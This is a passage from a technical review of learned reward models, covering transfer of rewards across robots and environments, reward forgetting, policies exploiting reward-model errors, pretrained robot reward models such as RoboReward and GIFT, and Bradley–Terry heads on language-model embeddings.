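The alternative fails because it gives the bonus for turning the lid in a particular direction. If the model's inputs were the lid's positions before and after each turn, any turn that loosened the lid would earn the bonus, and the same shaping would do no harm on the new bottle. Features that describe results are safer here for the same reason that fingertip forces were safer than joint angles when the pestle replaced the box.

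### Moving a reward to a new maze or a new body

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the shaping by making the learned reward depend only on the state. In their method, AIRL, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from those of the current policy, while the policy learns to make its steps look like the expert's. The classifier uses the function

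$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The $h$ terms can absorb the shaping, and only $g$ is carried over to the new environment. In the jar example, $h$ can represent progress while $g$ represents the open lid. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward, apart from a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic and meets a condition on how its states connect.

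Two simulations tested the method. In one, an agent learned from demonstrations that went round the left side of a wall, then had to reach the same goal round the right side. In the other, the demonstrations showed a four-legged "ant" running, and two of its legs were disabled and shrunk for the test. The table shows the average true reward over five runs.

| What the new environment received | Maze | Ant |
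|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward based on states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward based on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from the old environment | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward in the maze. The ant trained on it scored only 41% as much as one trained on the true reward, but it did learn to turn round and crawl with its two remaining legs. The version that also used actions failed in both tests, and in the maze it led the agent towards the blocked path. This comparison is good evidence about inputs because the learning method was otherwise the same. But a state-only reward was not enough by itself, since an earlier adversarial method that scored whole attempts instead of single steps failed both tests even with one.

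*f-IRL* (2020) reports a return of 232.5 on the modified ant for another method of learning rewards from demonstrations. That figure is for the best run with up to 50 demonstrations, so it is not directly comparable with Fu and colleagues' averages.

In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) object that many true rewards depend on actions too, because they penalise large movements. A state-only reward cannot express such a penalty. Fu and colleagues' own results without transfer suggest that leaving actions out can reduce performance. On a simulated running cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with actions in the reward and 892 without them.

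The choice of state features also affects how easily a reward can be reused. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) points out that disabling different legs changes how an ant's legs move, but has little effect on the range of positions and movements of its torso. A reward based on the torso should therefore be easier to reuse, though it would be a poor choice if people also cared how the legs moved.

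### Demonstrations in more than one environment

Unless rewards are restricted, for example to depend only on the state, one environment is often not enough to learn a reward that works in others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for many models of how demonstrators act, a reward learned under one set of dynamics may lead to different best policies than the true reward when the dynamics change. One reason is that a demonstrator's choices depend only on each action's average reward. Suppose a pull on a lid is equally likely to open it or to slip. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for opening and 0 for slipping. On a greasy lid where every pull slips, the first reward still gives 1 for pulling, while the second gives 0.

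Demonstrations in another environment can resolve some of this ambiguity. If a person also opens a bottle with a reversed thread, a bonus for turning anticlockwise no longer explains what they do. Earlier guarantees for two environments assumed exact knowledge of the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the conditions for those guarantees are too weak when the learner has only demonstrations. They prove that a reward can transfer to any dynamics if at least two experts demonstrate in sufficiently different environments, and that one expert can be enough for small local changes to the dynamics.

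Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where the expert should demonstrate next. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, the learner estimates how much the expert's behaviour would change if the weights changed. If a combination of weights has no effect on behaviour in an environment, no number of demonstrations there can determine it. The learner starts by using every environment in turn, then picks the environment that gives the most information about the most uncertain combinations.

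After $n$ rounds, the loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly as $1/n$, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. A person must still list the right features, and for environments outside the available set, the guarantee includes an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

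### New preferences that overwrite an old task

A reward model can also fail after it has learned a task correctly. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) started with a reward for closing a drawer and adapted it to a person who wanted the robot to approach from the right. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network, and after 200 comparisons it left only a narrow set of situations with a high reward. The resulting policy avoided the left side, but could push the table instead of closing the drawer. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting. The new comparisons contained very little information about the value of closing the drawer, so the network could fit them without preserving the reward for doing so.

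Their remedy freezes the original weights $W_0$ in each layer and learns a small addition:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 256 rows and 256 columns, ordinary fine-tuning changes 65,536 numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain only 8,192 numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model gives exactly the old rewards at first. The low-rank addition can still change the reward for the original task, but deleting it restores the old model.

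Marta and colleagues tested the low-rank method against ordinary fine-tuning on six simulated tasks, using two different numbers of comparisons for each task, from 20 to 400 overall. About 10% of the answers were wrong. In all 12 settings, the low-rank method kept a higher average return on the original task. With 200 comparisons on a button-pressing task, for example, its average return was 1,044, compared with 210 for ordinary fine-tuning.

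Part of this advantage may have come from adapting less. The low-rank method satisfied the new preference better in eight of the 12 settings, but ordinary fine-tuning did better in the other four, three of which used the smaller number of comparisons. Marta and colleagues also tried fitting the old and new comparisons together, but this did not remove the conflict between the new preference and the original task. It did better on the new preference in seven settings, but worse on the original task in 11.

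The experiments also included two real robots, with a program answering the comparisons. A four-legged robot had to follow a person while staying on one side. It succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts with the low-rank method and in two of 20 with ordinary fine-tuning. With SURF, a method that creates extra training examples from the comparisons, it succeeded in 15 of 20 but came close to a collision in 40% of attempts, against 10% with the low-rank method. A robot arm pushed a real drawer 2.6 cm on average with the low-rank method and almost no distance with ordinary fine-tuning. None of the methods closed the drawer completely, because its spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

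Hejna and Sadigh also adapt a pretrained reward, but their robots did not have to keep doing an earlier task. Forgetting matters when someone corrects a grasp reward for one object and expects it to still work for the others. Marta and colleagues warn that a low-rank change may be too small if the new task needs a very different reward.

### How a policy finds the errors

The more attempts a policy makes, the larger the errors it is likely to find in the reward model. Suppose that 100 unfamiliar attempts are all equally bad and that the model's errors on them are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 errors is about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 attempts it is about 3.2, although the model is just as accurate.

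The feeding task shows how large this effect can be with few labels. A reward learned from 780 comparisons of 40 attempts scored the policy trained on it at 91 and the good policy at 13, although their true rewards were −153 and 129.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a learned reward model could train new policies from scratch. A simulated cheetah first learned to run while the reward model learned from comparisons of its attempts. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies, with 50 runs per setting. For the same number of comparisons, the longer the original policy had trained, the better it performed and the worse the new policies did.

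McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained original policy produces mostly good attempts, so the comparisons contain little information about bad ones. A fresh policy starts with bad attempts, so the learned reward guides it poorly.

They also tested a small world with two rooms, where the agent earned a reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy seldom visited the outer room, and the reward network sometimes assigned very high rewards to places there. With a single reward network, many new policies did much worse than the original, and some earned a true reward close to zero. When they averaged five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

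Averaging helps because the networks overrate different places. In the example with 100 attempts, averaging five independent models would reduce the highest error from about 2.5 to 1.1. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the networks share. Five networks trained on attempts in front of the face would probably all predict higher rewards behind the head, and their agreement would make a wrong prediction look certain. A Gaussian process can also be overconfident if its length scale is too long, as it was for the paper cup.

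Another approach is pessimism, which lowers the reward for unfamiliar behaviour. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the attempts used to learn the reward, then penalised behaviour it classed as unfamiliar. They tried four penalty strengths across a thousandfold range, and the policies got worse. The classifier was fixed before policy training, which apparently produced behaviour that both the classifier and the reward model scored wrongly. This result counts against a fixed classifier of this kind but does not rule out other forms of pessimism.

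Collecting more comparisons during training did not solve the problem either. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with older attempts, and continued training the reward model and the policy. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. They call this a preliminary exploration, and it conflicts with a result from Daniel and colleagues, whose robot recovered from its thumb failure after it requested new ratings. That robot's reward model had only five inputs, which may have made its mistakes easier to correct.

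### Warning signs

The most direct check is to train a fresh policy on the frozen reward and watch what it does, preferably in a simulation with changed objects or dynamics. Good behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is right. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) added a second goal to a simple simulated world. The learned reward's outputs became very different from the true reward, but policies trained on the two rewards performed almost equally well.

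They found such errors with saliency maps, which show how much the predicted reward changes when each input changes. Tien and colleagues used the same technique to find the weight on joint speed and the mistake about the spoon. The technique requires someone who knows which inputs should affect the reward, and in which direction.

Tien and colleagues also measured how much the new policy's behaviour differed from the attempts used to learn the reward. Hiding the food raised this difference from 4.7 to 45.7, which was a clear warning. But with noisy answers in the largest reaching dataset, it fell from 7.4 to 6.7, so a small difference does not mean the learned reward is right. EPIC does not help before deployment because it requires the true reward.

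| Cause of failure | Possible sign before deployment | Tested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature | The predicted reward changes with an input that should not matter | Removing such features helped greatly in reaching, but not in feeding |
| Useful feature that varies over too narrow a range | The training attempts cover only one side of the best value | More comparisons raised success in feeding from 6% to 60% |
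| Missing feature | A fresh policy behaves very differently from the training attempts | Adding the food features raised success from 4% to 97% |
| Rule too complex to learn from the raw inputs | A fresh policy fails despite plenty of data | Adding a feature for a completed scratch helped greatly |
| Inconsistent answers | A fresh policy fails although held-out accuracy is high | Tien and colleagues tested none |
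| Old dynamics absorbed into the reward | A fresh policy fails when a simulation changes the dynamics | State-only rewards, or demonstrations in different environments |
| New preferences overwrite the old task | Successful attempts at the old task lose their high scores | A low-rank update preserved more of the old task, sometimes with less adaptation |
| High rewards for unfamiliar behaviour | The highest predictions lie outside the training data | Averaging five models worked in a small world; a fixed penalty and further comparisons failed in Tien and colleagues' tests |

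## Tests of pretrained robot reward models on unseen objects

Adding the right feature fixed several of the rewards that failed in simulation, but someone had to know which feature was missing. Large pretrained models may reduce this problem, because they have learned from huge collections of images, video and text and can supply features for objects that nobody has demonstrated to the robot. A person then gives few or no demonstrations of the task and doesn't have to label the new object.

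This changes what "few samples" means. The reward model trained on six ratings of the box had almost no other evidence about good grasps. With a pretrained model, the number of labels measures how much work the person does, but not how much data the reward depends on. The model in *RoboReward*, for example, needs no labels for a new task, but it learned from 45,072 scored episodes. It also started from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and had already learned from far more data.

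### Similar in appearance, name or purpose

Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot later finds a dish scrubber, a toothbrush and some modelling clay. The scrubber looks most like the paintbrush and the toothbrush has the most similar name, but the person would want the clay because it is also an art supply. *GIFT* tests which of these three kinds of similarity works best for applying a learned reward to new objects.

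The method first gives the language model GPT-4o pairs of paths through the same scene. The person demonstrated one path in each pair, and the other comes from a simple controller, such as one that takes the shortest route. Each path is a list of feature values, such as the distance between two objects, with each feature described in words. GPT-4o has to explain the person's preference in terms of object categories. If the person steers coffee around a laptop, a good answer is that liquids should stay away from electronics. Peng and colleagues also compared paths this way but used the answer to add a feature to the reward.

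GPT-4o then turns this intent into a yes-or-no question about objects, such as whether something is an art supply. Finally, it matches each new object to one from the demonstrations or labels it a distractor. The program repeats the matching ten times and keeps the most common answer.

If $\omega$ is the inferred intent and $K(s,s'\mid\omega)$ is the similarity of two states under that intent, the method replaces a new state $s'$ with

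$$f_\omega(s')=\arg\max_{s\in S_{\text{train}}}K(s,s'\mid\omega)$$

and then applies the old reward to the result. Only the identities of the objects change, while positions and movements stay the same. Suppose the learned reward is twice the paintbrush's final closeness to the backpack, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a new path leaves the clay at a closeness of 0.9, and GPT-4o has matched the clay to the paintbrush, the path earns 1.8. Packing the toothbrush earns nothing if GPT-4o has labelled it a distractor.

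### How this resembles choosing a kernel

The function $K$ acts as a kernel because it determines which old examples affect the prediction for a new object. The person's intent acts like the length scales in automatic relevance determination. For example, clay counts as similar to a paintbrush if the person is packing art supplies, but not if they are setting aside painting supplies.

The *GIFT* experiments allow only similarities of 0 and 1, and the new object takes over the reward of a single match, whereas a Gaussian process uses its kernel to combine many ratings with different weights. Treating all art supplies as interchangeable saves data, just as treating two fingers as interchangeable does, but it carries the same risk. If GPT-4o matches an open pot of paint to the paintbrush, the reward cannot penalise tipping the pot over.

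The experiment used a simulated robot arm and four tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping up around a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. The last two had two possible intents each, such as storing valuables or storing electronics. The researchers kept the learned reward fixed and changed only the measure of similarity. The visual measure compared image features from the DINO network, and the language measure compared descriptions of the objects using BERT, an earlier language model. For each scene, the researchers sampled 250 pairs of paths and counted how often the reward favoured the path a person with the true intent would prefer.

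Similarity of intent beat the next best measure by 20% for the backpack and drawer and by 7% for the mug and spill. The visual and language measures need a cut-off below which an object counts as a distractor. Even with the cut-off that worked best on the test objects, these measures made many errors, and a cut-off that worked well for one kind of misleading object worked badly for another.

This is close to the comparison of kernels that Daniel and colleagues left to future work. GPT-4o is also much more powerful than BERT, so the researchers tested it without the inferred intent. This version did worse too and often missed relevant objects, so a better language model alone was not enough.

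However, the version without the intent received only the objects' names, not how the person had moved them, so it could not have inferred whether the person was packing art supplies or reading material. The visual and language measures could not adapt to the demonstrations either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that similarity should depend on what the person wants, but weaker evidence that a language model is the best way to make it do so. A fairer comparison would be with a visual kernel whose weights were fitted to the same demonstrations.

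*GIFT* also gives a bound on the error that the matching introduces:

$$\big|R_\theta(f_\omega(\xi'))-R_\theta(\xi')\big|\le L\sum_t\big(1-K(f_\omega(s'_t),s'_t\mid\omega)\big),$$

where $\xi'$ is the new path and $L$ limits how quickly the reward can change as similarity falls. This is less reassuring than it looks. The bound compares the new score with the score that the learned reward $R_\theta$ would have given the path without any matching. The method exists because that score is unreliable for new objects, so being close to it doesn't make the new score right.

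On a real robot arm, the researchers used the reward to score sets of four ready-made paths, each moving a different new object. The reward favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone, as the person wanted. The researchers did not train a policy by trial and error on the reward, so the experiments don't show whether a policy would find paths that the reward scores too highly. They also gave GPT-4o the objects' names, whereas a working robot would have to recognise the objects from its camera.

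### Five demonstrations and a short program

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, try to make the reward independent of appearance. For each task, a person or a detector marks the gripper, the object and the target once in a reference image. A pretrained image model finds the same regions at the start of each new attempt, and another program tracks points on them in three dimensions. The reward model receives only the paths of these points, measured relative to the objects.

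The language model GPT-4.1 then writes a short program that estimates progress from the paths. An optimiser adjusts the numbers in the program, such as thresholds, to fit three of the five demonstrations. A program scores well if its estimate rises during a successful demonstration and it identifies the right stage of the task. GPT-4.1 uses the scores on all five demonstrations to revise the program, and the cycle repeats. The whole process takes one to eight hours per task.

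The robot still receives a separate reward of 1 for success. The program supplies potential-based shaping, so its errors can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best, by a theorem that Xu and colleagues prove. The potential depends on where the objects are, not on which way the robot turns or pushes, so it avoids the problem with the reversed bottle thread.

Xu and colleagues tested the programs on eight simulated tasks. They mixed successful, partly successful and random attempts and measured how well each reward model's ranking of them agreed with the simulator's reward, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table compares the programs with two visual reward models, which received the same five demonstrations in addition to much larger training sets.

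| Change from the demonstrations | Program | ReWiND | LIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting positions from the same range | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Objects and gripper moved by 40 cm | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Camera turned by 30° | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Objects with a new colour and size | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The program did best in every test, but its lead was smallest on changed objects, where its agreement fell by 0.27 and ReWiND's by only 0.08. A program that ignores colour can still fail on a larger object, perhaps because its thresholds suit the original size.

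The policy results on a real robot were much clearer. After learning a reward for opening one box, the robot had 30 minutes to learn to open each of two others, which differed in colour, texture and size. It opened one in 18 of 20 attempts and the other in 17 of 20. With ReWiND's reward, or with only the reward for success, it never succeeded. Both new boxes had the same kind of hinge as the first, so the test gives little evidence about boxes with sliding lids.

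Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a neural network that received the same point paths, which is another test of how much the form of the reward matters when the features stay fixed. Agreement with the true ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60 on the original range of positions, but only from 0.57 to 0.52 on shifted positions. On shifted positions, it fell to 0.47 when positions were not measured relative to the objects, and to 0.42 with three demonstrations instead of five. Xu and colleagues call the program's structure the decisive factor, but these figures suggest that the features and the number of demonstrations mattered more for shifted positions.

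Testing a reward model only on successful attempts can mislead. In those attempts, the network's estimates rose with time more reliably than the program's, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.97. The network had learned how successful attempts unfold, but it was worse than the program at recognising failures, which were not among the demonstrations.

Five demonstrations were enough only if they were varied. On a lever-pulling task, agreement on shifted positions was 0.92 when the demonstrations covered the full range of positions, 0.71 when they covered half of it, and 0.17 when they covered an eighth. Agreement on the original task stayed near 0.9 in all three cases, so a test without shifted positions would not have shown the drop. This pattern matches the theory of covariate shift.

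### Touch instead of sight

*TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of information as the box and pestle study, but in far more detail. A sensor on each of two fingers records how its surface deforms across a grid of points. A neural network predicts how much of the task is complete from the sequence of these deformation maps. It is trained on successful attempts, successful attempts partly played in reverse, and failed attempts, for which the target is always 0.

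The network learned each simulated task from 200 successes and 800 failures, and each real task from 40 successes and 40 failures, which is more than a few samples. But the object was in the same position in every training attempt for a task, so the study still tests whether the reward works in situations missing from the training data.

At new positions, the tactile reward still scored successes well above failures. ReWiND, trained on video of the same attempts, failed there. Even when ReWiND was trained on several positions, the gap between its scores for successes and failures shrank from 0.5 to 0.1 at unseen positions. The contact between a finger and a peg is much the same wherever the peg lies on the table, but the camera image changes.

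Wu, Chang and colleagues took a tactile reward learned from placing a box and used it for placing a can. Without retraining, it distinguished successes from failures and helped a new policy learn faster. As with the pestle, transfer was tested on only one pair of objects, in one direction. The policy also received a hand-written reward for reaching, lifting, moving and placing the can, so the tactile reward did not have to teach the whole task. The researchers did not test the visual reward on the can, so its collapse is evidence about new positions, not new objects.

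The tactile model discards the overall strength of the grip. Wu, Chang and colleagues divide every value in a sequence of maps by the largest one before the network receives the sequence, because absolute deformation can differ a lot between objects. Daniel and colleagues instead kept the size of each fingertip force but not the pattern of contact.

| Input to the reward model | A difference it can represent | A difference it cannot represent |
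|---|---|---|
| Five fingertip force magnitudes | A weak grip and a firm one | Equal forces on a knife's handle and on its blade |
| Touch maps divided by their largest value | A steady grip and one that slips | Two grips with the same pattern, one twice as hard |
| Paths of points on the objects | A lid that rises and one that stays shut | A loose grip and a firm one, until something moves |

Scaling the maps should help when a light object replaces a heavy one, because a secure grip on each may produce the same pattern at different strengths. It is a poor choice for the paper cup, because the model has to learn the right force. With scaled maps, the model could learn to avoid 6 N only if the cup's buckling also changed the pattern.

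Touch and vision can also complement each other. When the simulated robot assembled gears, the visual reward stopped rising once the gripper reached the object, while the tactile reward kept rising until the end. Policies trained with both rewards learned faster. When the robot threaded a nut, a hand-written tactile reward that gave a bonus whenever the robot held the object did worse than the learned one. Daniel and colleagues did not make this kind of comparison on the pestle, nor did Wu, Chang and colleagues on the can.

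On a real arm, the tactile reward raised the success rate for picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. The policies learned from recorded attempts that a person had labelled as successes or failures, so the improvement also depended on those labels.

### One reward model for many robots

*GIFT*, the written programs and the tactile networks all need data for each task. A general-purpose reward model can instead score tasks it was not trained on, given a video and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out". The main difficulty in training one is finding examples of failure, because most large robot datasets contain mainly successes.

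*RoboReward* makes examples of failure from videos of successes. If a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a program may pair it with the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, which the robot has not done. Another program cuts videos short before the task is complete. The training data also include RoboArena, a collection of real successes and failures scored by people. The trained models score each episode from 1 to 5.

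The benchmark has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, and people checked each episode's score. The better of the two *RoboReward* models had an average error of 0.67 points, the smallest of the 22 models tested. GPT-5 mini had an average error of 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots, had one of 0.91. The ranking dates from January 2026, so it does not cover the newest general models.

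The developers of the benchmark also trained the model that scored highest on it, and the test partly favours their method. In every dataset except RoboArena, all the failures come from the same relabelling and cutting that produced the training data. When the researchers trained their smaller model without these artificial failures, its average error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, the error barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.80. The researchers point out that RoboArena uses only one type of robot, and conclude that the artificial failures help the model generalise across robots and scenes. The model may also have learned to recognise artificial failures, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

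Performance also varied across datasets. The top model's average error was 1.39 on a dataset from one two-armed robot, more than twice its overall error. GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37.

The policy test avoids artificial failures. A real arm practised two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data, starting from a policy that already had some skill. The table shows its success rate over 20 attempts.

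| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| *RoboReward* | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gains over the starting policy with rewards from a person or from *RoboReward* are too large to be chance, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's gain on the monkey task is one extra success in 20 attempts, which could easily be chance. In simulation, the same researchers compared versions of a reward model from different stages of training and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the success of the resulting policies. Nearly all of these versions had been trained on the tasks in question, so the correlation may be weaker for unfamiliar tasks.

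### Rival tests of the same models

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains on videos from 24 sources, including real robots, people handling objects and simulations. It uses time as the label, so a frame 30% of the way through a successful video gets a progress score of 0.3. This requires no human scoring, but it assumes that every task advances at a steady rate. A robot that spends half the video lining up a peg makes little visible progress in that time, yet its score rises by 0.5.

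On held-out videos, the progress model's average error was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.38 for the same vision-language model before this training. That is still large, since a model that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of only 0.27 if the 11 possible scores were equally common in the test. The model did much better at identifying success in 80 attempts at the simulated tasks used for policy training. Given a successful and an unsuccessful observation, it scored the successful one higher at least 87% of the time. The error on videos may be large because time is a poor label for the progress of a single frame.

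The policy test used ManiSkill3, a simulator that was not among the 24 sources. The policy trained on the progress reward succeeded 58.9% of the time, up from 55.6% before this training, while training on the simulator's true reward raised success to 60.7%. The learned reward gave about two thirds of the gain from the true reward, but both gains were small. Wu, Yuan and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, so a difference of three percentage points could be due to chance in training.

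They also ran two rival reward models on the same tasks. *Robometer* reached 57.4% and *RoboReward* 53.4%, which is worse than no further training. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes *Robometer* as a single model that learns to predict progress, success and preferences between attempts. *RoboReward*'s result is low partly because its developers trained it to score whole episodes, whereas this test required a score every ten steps.

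Developers tend to choose tasks that suit their own model, so a test by a rival team is useful. But the rival team has the same incentive, and its own model came first in this test. Two other teams, both promoting an alternative, also found that ReWiND did badly in their comparisons.

The real-robot results in *Large Reward Models* are stronger. The robot made 60 attempts at each of four tasks, and the reward model's scores determined which attempts, or which parts of them, it should imitate. Success rose on all four tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points. When the vision-language model without reward training chose the attempts, success rose on two tasks and fell on the other two, including opening a drawer, where it fell from 47% to 18%. The robot learned from attempts it had already made, so it had little chance to search for behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. A person could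 also have picked out the successful attempts, but Wu, Yuan and colleagues do not report how well that would have worked.

### Comparing the scene with a picture of success

*RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) obtains a reward from a world model, a neural network that predicts what the camera will show next. Given the first image and an instruction, the network generates video until it predicts that the task is complete. The last image becomes the goal image. The policy receives one reward for making the scene look more like the goal image and another when the network predicts that the task is complete.

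This reward relies on visual similarity, which did badly in *GIFT* when comparing a new object with an old one. Here, both images should show the same new object, so a scrubber that looks like a paintbrush causes no confusion if the generated goal shows the right object in the backpack. The hard part is generating the goal, which requires depicting an unfamiliar object and interpreting the instruction correctly.

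Tang and colleagues trained the world model on more than 300,000 simulated attempts with 20 objects in 80 scenes. They argue that the alternatives to their reward, hand-written rewards and separate reward models, generalise poorly. They report that their policies performed 37.5% better on average outside the training scenes than policies trained with other methods. The world model also replaces the simulator for training, so this figure does not show how much of the gain came from the type of reward.

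### New to the robot, but not to the pretrained model

Few of these tests used an object that was new to every part of the system. *GIFT* kept the test objects out of the demonstrations, but its method relies on GPT-4o's knowledge of objects, and GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included text about modelling clay and iPhones. It is also unclear how many objects were new. The abstract mentions over 50 unseen objects, but the description of the experiment gives over 50 as the total before the split into training and test sets.

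*RoboReward* splits its training and test data by task wording, so the same mug can appear in both under different instructions. *Large Reward Models* holds out a whole simulator but does not check whether similar objects appear in its 24 sources. The tactile study has the clearest case of a new object, a can, because its reward model had learned only from placing a box.

Knowing whether the robot's knowledge came from demonstrations or from pretraining helps predict when the method will fail, though it doesn't matter to someone who just wants a bag packed. Pretraining helps most with preferences that many people share, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. It helps much less with a person who packs only the brushes that belonged to her grandmother, because nothing in a general dataset distinguishes those brushes from any others. Her few demonstrations would have to supply that information,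 and none of these experiments tested such a preference.

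## Language reward models fitted to few comparisons

Chatbot research has collected far more evidence about individual preferences than robot research has. The PRISM dataset records which chatbot replies 1,500 people from 75 countries preferred. A reward model for text scores a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and usually learns from people's choices between two replies. The prompt takes the place of the object. A reward model fitted to replies about cooking may have to score replies about tax, or score replies for a new user who has made only four comparisons.

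A language model turns the prompt $x$ and reply $y$ into a list of numbers called an embedding, $o=\phi(x,y)$, which is often several thousand numbers long. If researchers leave the language model unchanged, the embedding provides fixed features, as the five fingertip forces do. They then use the comparisons to fit only the reward head, a small function that takes the embedding as input.

### A linear head is a linear kernel

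The Bradley–Terry model began as a way to rank players from the results of their games. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that reward models use it under very different conditions. A public ranking of 130 chatbots draws on more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot takes part in over 26,000. In reward modelling, each reply typically appears in just one. That is too little to estimate a separate score for every reply, and such scores would not apply to new replies anyway. The reward model therefore has to predict the score from features. With a linear head, $R(o)=\mathbf{w}^\top o$, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

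$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\mathbf{w}^\top(o_1-o_2)\big)},$$

which is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings.

Now suppose that, before any comparisons, each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\alpha$. The covariance of two rewards is then

$$k(o,o')=\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{w}^\top o)(\mathbf{w}^\top o')\big]=\tfrac1\alpha\,o^\top o'.$$

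A linear head with a Gaussian prior on its weights is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel on the embeddings. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses this model to calculate the uncertainty of each predicted reward.

A head with 4,096 weights can learn little from four comparisons, as the kernel shows. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two embeddings in comparison $i$, the fitted weights are a combination of the four differences, $\sum_i c_i\,d_i$, with coefficients $c_i$ set by the fit. The predicted reward gap for a new pair with difference $d_*$ is then $\sum_i c_i\,d_i^\top d_*$. If $d_*$ is perpendicular to all four old differences, the gap is zero and the model gives each reply a 50% chance. For instance, if both replies were equally polite in every comparison, the answers contain no evidence about politeness. *From Approximation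 to Emergence* (2026) notes that developers' choice of rejected replies determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

A linear head also cannot make the effect of one feature depend on another, a weakness that linear rewards showed in objectworld. To learn that someone wants short answers about train times and long ones about grief, it needs a feature that combines length and subject. An embedding may already contain such a feature because the language model processes the prompt and reply together. If it doesn't, a small neural network or a set of decision trees can form the combination.

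### Different heads on the same embeddings

Sun, Shen and Ton kept the embeddings fixed and compared three heads. One was a small neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. The other two, a neural network and a tree ensemble called LightGBM, learned to classify each reply on its own as a winner or a loser. Each head then picked the best of 500 replies to each new prompt. A larger "golden" reward model, which had also supplied the training labels, scored the picks.

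The classifiers generally chose better replies than the Bradley–Terry network, and did so at every size tested between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons, but the Bradley–Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Two of the heads were neural networks, so the training objective made a measurable difference even with the same features and a similar function. The experiment did not include a linear head or a Gaussian process with a nonlinear kernel, and 5,000 comparisons is far more than one person would give.

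The same paper proves that a neural network head eventually learns the true reward, up to a constant. The guarantee is of little use for small samples. Apart from logarithms, its error bound shrinks as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+a)\beta}{(1+a)\beta+d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding, $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the reward and $a$ limits how often preferences are nearly certain. With $d=2{,}048$, $\beta=2$ and $a=1$, halving the bound takes about $10^{154}$ times as many comparisons. If a head learns from a few hundred, the reward must depend on the embedding in a much simpler way than the theorem allows for.

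Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, tested heads on fixed embeddings against reward models that also adjusted the features by fine-tuning the language model, using 500 to 10,000 comparisons. The heads did as well or better when there were few comparisons or when label error rates were near 45%. They also matched the fine-tuned models on Anthropic's harmlessness data at every size. On its helpfulness data, a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters gave better results than the heads and gained more from additional and cleaner labels. Adjusting the features was therefore worthwhile only when there were enough good comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, fine-tuning took 79 minutes on a graphics processor, while LightGBM trained in eight seconds on an ordinary processor.

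A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel would be a natural fourth head, since it was the usual choice in the robot studies. If every embedding has length 1, this kernel becomes

$$k(o,o')=\exp\left(-\frac{1-o^\top o'}{\ell^2}\right),$$

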